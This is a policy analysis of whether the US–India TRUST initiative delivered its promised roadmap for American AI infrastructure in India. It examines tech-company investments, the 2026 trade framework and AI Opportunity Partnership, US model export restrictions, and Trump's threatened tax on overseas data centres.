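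This is not enough to refute Rhodium. If capacity triples in three years, it grows by about 44% a year, and "double-digit" growth could mean 15% or 60%. Companies that sell cloud services are also unlikely to report weak demand for them. An eye-screening tool may be very valuable and still need far less than a gigawatt.

Rhodium's evidence is also incomplete. Idle subsidised compute is a better measure of demand from the startups and researchers who might rent it than of demand from the hundreds of millions of Indians who use YouTube, WhatsApp or Google Search. Serving those users could use a good share of these data centres' capacity without anyone in India renting a GPU.

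The Indian government largely concedes the point about foreign customers in its case for the tax holiday. Its publicity office, the Press Information Bureau, cites rising global demand for AI compute and competition between countries for data centres as reasons for the policy. The tax terms fit these reasons, since they exempt income from foreign customers and leave domestic sales under the ordinary rules. Reliance likewise says that Jamnagar will serve Meta's global infrastructure. Selling computing to the world can be a good business, and the November 2026 chip rule restricts only one group of potential customers, Chinese companies. But IMPRI and others expected the main benefit to be computing for India's own AI industry.

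### Did the roadmap cause any of this?

TRUST probably prompted little of this investment, since several of the plans are older than the initiative. In May 2023, Amazon's *AWS's long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores* put the cloud division's planned total investment in India at $16.4 billion by 2030, including $3.7 billion spent by the end of 2022. A month later, Amazon raised its target across all businesses to $26 billion by 2030, according to The Star's *Amazon raises investment in India to $26 billion by 2030* (2023). Microsoft announced its $3 billion investment in January 2025, a month before Trump and Modi met.

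Most of the AI spending in Amazon's December 2025 announcement may come from its 2023 plan. That plan called for spending $12.7 billion over eight years. Spread evenly, about $7.9 billion of that would fall between 2026 and 2030, close to the roughly $8 billion for AI and cloud in the December plan. The match could be a coincidence, since Amazon hasn't explained how the plans overlap. If the December plan does include the earlier money, Amazon made its first large new AI commitment after TRUST in June 2026, for $13 billion.

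None of the companies credits TRUST or the roadmap in its announcements. Google comes closest, with a line about "anchoring the next phase of the U.S.–India tech cooperation". Microsoft writes that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Modi discussed "the country's AI roadmap", meaning India's own roadmap rather than the joint one. Amazon and Reliance both stress the Indian government's priorities. Companies tend to flatter the government whose permits they need, so their not mentioning a joint plan with the United States doesn't show that it had no influence on their investments.

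It is more telling that Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced their plans in the worst months of the tariff dispute, when no roadmap had been published and the trade talks had slipped. They also announced them before the tax holiday, so it could have influenced only later decisions unless officials had told the companies it was coming. Other factors seem enough to explain the investments: India has a huge number of users and low building costs, and ICICI Securities points to shortages of data-centre capacity in the United States and Europe. Amazon is making similar investments elsewhere, including a planned €33.7 billion in Spain, which is more than its AI and cloud budget for India.

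US–India diplomacy may have had some indirect influence on the investments. Jaishankar and Bean present them as part of technology cooperation that has sustained the leaders' February 2025 commitment, and a promise by Trump and Modi might well reassure a company planning to spend billions over five years. The worldwide repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule may have helped Google too. But Jaishankar and Bean also credit tax breaks, subsidies and better infrastructure in India for several of the projects. Raja Mohan instead sees private investment reinforcing the alignment between the two governments. That fits the order of events better, because the companies had committed most of their money before India and the United States signed anything on AI in February 2026.

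## The agreements of 2026 and the fate of the roadmap

In February 2026 the United States and India agreed on two texts that cover AI infrastructure. They announced a framework for a trade deal on 6 February and signed the AI Opportunity Partnership two weeks later. Neither text mentions the AI roadmap, which was already overdue.

### The trade framework

The framework was mostly an agreement to lower tariffs. The United States would cut its general tariff on Indian goods from 25% to 18% and drop the extra 25% it had imposed over India's purchases of Russian oil, as Curtis, Martyn and Gupta explain in *Repairing the Breach* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. India would cut tariffs on American industrial goods, and it said it intended to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other products over five years.

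In the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement*, the two governments also promised to "significantly increase trade in technology products", including GPUs and other data-centre goods, but set no quantity or date. The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule had never taken effect, so India could buy American chips without this promise.

Another clause, which may matter more for data centres, commits India to eliminate restrictive import licensing procedures that delay or limit sales of American information and communications technology. Slow licensing was already delaying data-centre hardware, so the trade negotiators had identified a real constraint and a remedy for it, as the roadmap was supposed to do. India also agreed to decide, within six months of the agreement's entry into force, whether to accept American or international standards and testing requirements in certain sectors. This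 deadline could serve as a milestone, but the agreement must still be concluded and enter into force before the six months start.

The two governments had only a framework for an interim agreement, which they promised to "work towards finalizing". Curtis and colleagues mistakenly write at one point that the governments had signed the interim deal in February. In the spring, progress stopped while both countries waited to see how a US Supreme Court ruling would affect American tariffs, according to Outlook Business' *US Secretary Marco Rubio to Visit India Amid Trade Talks*. The deal was still "proposed" on 20 October, when the Daily Pioneer published *Marco Rubio begins three-day India visit amid trade talks and bilateral tensions* (2026), and negotiators were still working on it in November. No signed trade agreement had come to light by early December.

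The White House text does contain the word "roadmap", but this refers to the plan for the trade negotiations.

### The AI Opportunity Partnership

India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, on 20 February, during an AI summit in New Delhi. India and the United States signed the AI Opportunity Partnership at the same time. India's foreign ministry called the two agreements a milestone in relations, according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026).

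Much of the Partnership, which Kerala Kaumudi printed in *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), describes the two governments' attitude to AI. They want to get "beyond the paralysis of fear" and believe that failing to lead in AI is a significant risk for the free world. They set three priorities: regulation that favours innovation; cooperation on energy, minerals and chips; and private enterprise. The passage on private enterprise ends with a sentence on data centres and processors, taken mostly from the statement Trump and Modi issued a year earlier.

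| Subject | Trump and Modi, February 2025 | AI Opportunity Partnership, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The countries "will work together to enable" investment | They "intend to work together to enable" investment |
| Processors | Cooperation on "compute and processors for AI" | The same phrase |
| Regulation | Reduce regulatory barriers | Adopt rules that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" |
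| Protecting the technology | Address the "protections and controls necessary" | No equivalent, though AI ecosystems should be "secure and trusted" |
| Joint document | A roadmap for American infrastructure in India | None |
| Deadline | End of 2025 | None |
| Constraints | Financing, building, powering and connecting | None listed |
| Milestones | Promised | None |

The commitment to data centres weakened slightly, from "will" to "intend". The Partnership also omits the 2025 language about controls on American technology, which had been the main source of tension in the original promise. India may have welcomed the omission, but the United States kept the controls. In the trade framework two weeks earlier, the two governments had agreed to cooperate on export controls, and the American chip rule of November 2026 limited whom data centres in India could serve.

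Nor does the Partnership specify where the new data centres should be. The roadmap was for infrastructure "in India".

In June, 35 nations signed a joint statement on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica summit, according to Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs (South Asian Herald, 2026). The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, has the same three-part structure as the US–India version and repeats its promise on data centres almost word for word. The signatories also said they would explore jointly exporting their "AI stack". Four months after India signed its own version, most of what India had obtained on data centres was therefore available to dozens of other countries.

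### Was the roadmap delivered?

Web searches found no published roadmap. The searches did not cover everything on the two governments' websites or every answer given to the Indian parliament in 2026, so an obscure document could still exist. But several people who would probably have known about a roadmap wrote as though there wasn't one.

The best evidence that no roadmap had been published by June 2026 comes from Jaishankar and Bean, who wrote that month about the hurdles facing American AI infrastructure in India, almost exactly the subject the roadmap was supposed to cover. They mention the leaders' commitment "to develop a roadmap", then list Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership as the official channels that had endured. They don't cite a finished roadmap, and they compile their own list of hurdles. It would be strange for two specialists to do this if the governments had already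 published a roadmap.

The page on TRUST from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser is weaker evidence because it has no date. Its statement that milestones "were expected by end 2025" suggests that they were never met, and the office would have had good reason to link to a finished roadmap. But someone may have written the page in mid-2025, using the past tense for what the leaders had expected in February, and not updated it since.

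News reports support the same conclusion but add little. On 18 February 2026, seven weeks after the deadline, New Kerala's *US AI Advisor Urges India to Leverage American Innovation for Citizen Tools* (2026) still described producing the joint roadmap as a goal of TRUST. In May, when Rubio and Doval discussed the initiative in New Delhi, New Kerala (2026) called the roadmap "a key focus". Its description closely resembles the science adviser's page, including the mistaken reference to market access, so it is probably not independent.

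The main evidence that the roadmap may have existed is a March 2026 report by Curtis and colleagues, who consulted officials and experts in both countries. They write that the roadmap "signaled U.S. intent to address bottlenecks" and that it "should serve as the primary vehicle" for joint work on data centres. However, they don't quote any constraint or milestone from it, and the promise of a roadmap would have been enough to signal intent.

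Officials may also have written a roadmap without publishing it. A paper circulated privately among companies might barely count as "put forward". But the governments announced a general statement about AI as a milestone, so they would probably have announced a roadmap too.

The "U.S.-India AI and Emerging Technology Compact" is a proposal to the two governments, though it could be mistaken for an agreement between them. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published it with ORF America in February 2026. According to ORF America's *U.S.-India AI Cooperation Hinges on Standards and Infrastructure*, it proposes a standing council to align the two countries' AI standards.

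The only official candidate is therefore the AI Opportunity Partnership, and it does poorly on the four tests:

1. It is a published joint document, so it passes the first test if a text under another title can count.
2. It came 51 days late.
3. It does not name the constraints. The nearest it gets is a plan to explore joint projects on energy, minerals and chips, with no indication of what is holding up power for data centres in India.
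4. It has no milestones. The governments "aim", "seek" and "endeavor" to do various things, and an outsider could not mark any of them as done or not done.

The trade framework does better on the third test because of its clause on import licensing, and it includes a partial milestone. But it covers only a small part of what the roadmap was meant to do.

### Did the later agreements replace it?

Arguably, the two governments no longer needed a roadmap by February 2026. The US had abandoned the Diffusion Rule. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had announced huge investments without waiting for a roadmap, and India had proposed a long tax holiday for foreign cloud companies. In December 2025 India had also passed the SHANTI Act, which opens its nuclear industry to private and foreign companies, as Curtis and colleagues report. Nuclear reform was one of the promises the roadmap relied on. If officials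 could remove obstacles through budgets, laws and trade talks, negotiating a separate document about them may have seemed like a waste of time.

Pax Silica could also give India a part in making chips and processing minerals, whereas the roadmap was about American infrastructure on Indian soil. In June, Helberg connected the two efforts, citing TRUST and saying that Pax Silica "opens the door" to more work in both areas, according to Prokerala's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026). He also said India had "the potential to be a comprehensive partner", a fairly weak endorsement of a country that had joined four months earlier.

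This argument is stronger for the whole set of measures than for the AI Opportunity Partnership, which removed no obstacles, and stronger for money and chips than for the rest of the original list. Approvals, import permits and reliable power were still problems in 2026. Responsibility for them is spread across many ministries, states and utilities, so a joint list of who had to fix what, and by when, would still have been useful.

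The two governments also did not present the Partnership as a replacement. Its text credits the "vision" of TRUST but doesn't say whether the roadmap had been completed, postponed or dropped. The most likely explanation is that the roadmap lapsed without anyone deciding to cancel it, as officials turned their attention to other channels. This is a guess based on the order of events, since neither government seems to have explained what happened.

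### Access to American models

Data centres are of limited use to India's AI industry without good models to run on them. In June 2026 India was among the first countries to get wider access to Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Later that month the White House used export controls to block all foreign access to Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models, according to Jaishankar and Bean. They write that the decision raised concerns about how reliable the United States is as a partner and how dependent other countries have become on its AI.

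The block conflicted with Trump's own July 2025 order to promote AI exports, which created the American AI Exports Program. According to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, the program covers the whole "American AI stack", including chips, models, security tools and applications. A foreign buyer who accepts this offer becomes dependent on Washington at every layer. The June block showed Indian companies that they could lose access to a model within weeks of getting it, even when the two countries had no dispute over that model.

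There is a sensible case for restricting very capable models, as there is for restricting chips. The problem for India was that nobody had agreed in advance when Washington would do so. A roadmap could have set rules for this without promising India every new model. Even an agreed notice period, or a procedure for exempting existing customers, would have made it safer to build a business on American AI.

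### The autumn talks

In early September, Ambassador Gor was still highlighting progress on TRUST, along with the trade negotiations and Pax Silica, during a trip on which he also met Amazon executives (Mirza, 2026, *US envoy Sergio Gor meets Shubhanshu Shukla, highlights growing India-US partnership*).

On 14 October, Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio’s India visit, US National Security Council* (2026) reported that officials from the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy in the White House, were likely to visit India to revive technology ties. The word "revive" suggests that TRUST had been close to dormant, at least in the newspaper's view. Lalwani mentioned the planned visit two days later, but he relied on the same report. Both pieces were published before the visit was due, so they don't establish whether it took place or what it achieved.

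Lalwani noted that the Trump administration had begun a crackdown on Indian technology firms over alleged visa abuse only days before the planned trip, and thought this raised questions about whether its policies were coherent. He was more positive about the relationship as a whole. US–India trade grew by almost 12% in 2025 despite the tariffs, and he argued that cooperation on AI infrastructure, space and defence was deepening but got less public attention than the disputes, because failures are noticed at once and successes are often technical, hidden or slow.

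This is a good reason not to judge the whole relationship by one missing document. It is a weaker excuse for the roadmap, which private investors were also supposed to read.

Rubio visited India from 20 to 22 October. Afterwards Gor said the trip had advanced the partnership and renewed momentum for cooperation, according to IANS's *Rubio's India visit advanced partnership, renewed momentum for continued cooperation* (2026). Ambassadors say such things after most visits, so his statement is weak evidence that work on the roadmap had restarted.

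### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 17 November Trump attended a Quad meeting in Manila with Japan, Australia and India. Three days later, at the White House, he said that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He said that otherwise "China will take all of them" (Daly and Cooper, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, Associated Press, 2026).

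Trump gave no rate or start date for the tax and did not explain which companies would pay it. He had apparently just thought of it. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I haven't even said that to my people." It was also unclear whether he wanted a tax or a ban. He said that companies would not be allowed to build abroad, then that they could if they paid, and then that his administration would stop a proposed data centre in Finland.

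The threat may well never be carried out. No order or bill to do so was publicly known by early December. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and Democrats had just won control of Congress in the midterm elections (ABC News, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers*, 2026). Many voters also dislike having data centres nearby, which would make it harder for companies to move their foreign projects home.

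Taken literally, though, the tax would cover India. Trump spoke of "other countries" and is not reported to have exempted partners or members of Pax Silica. How much each company would pay would depend on what counts as building. Microsoft and Amazon, which run their own cloud regions in India, would be obvious targets. Meta might avoid the tax because it will only lease its Jamnagar site. Google, which is developing the Visakhapatnam campus with an Indian partner, would be somewhere in between. A tax on building could therefore push American companies to rent from Indian conglomerates, without bringing many data centres back to the United States.

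It could also undo some of the benefit of India's tax holiday. If the United States taxed the same projects, the tax revenue India gave up could go to the US Treasury. Companies that planned around Indian tax rules lasting until 2047 would have to reconsider.

Companies also have practical reasons to build data centers near their users. The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that distance delays time-sensitive work such as processing payments, and that moving large amounts of data over long distances can be expensive. American companies with hundreds of millions of users in India therefore cannot serve them equally well in all respects from data centers in the United States.

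The threat directly contradicts the two governments' 2025 promise to identify existing constraints, because one of them would be adding a new constraint by taxing building in India.

The conflict with the American AI Exports Program is less complete. The United States could sell chips, servers and models to Indian companies while discouraging its own companies from owning data centres in India. "U.S.-origin" infrastructure would then mean American equipment in Indian-owned buildings, one of the two meanings that the 2025 wording left open. India might prefer this arrangement, since it wants more control over its computing. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the main exporters of American AI, and they deliver much of it through data centres near their customers. If they had to keep their data centres in the United States, other suppliers, including the Chinese ones that Trump said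 he was worried about, would have a better chance of winning those customers.
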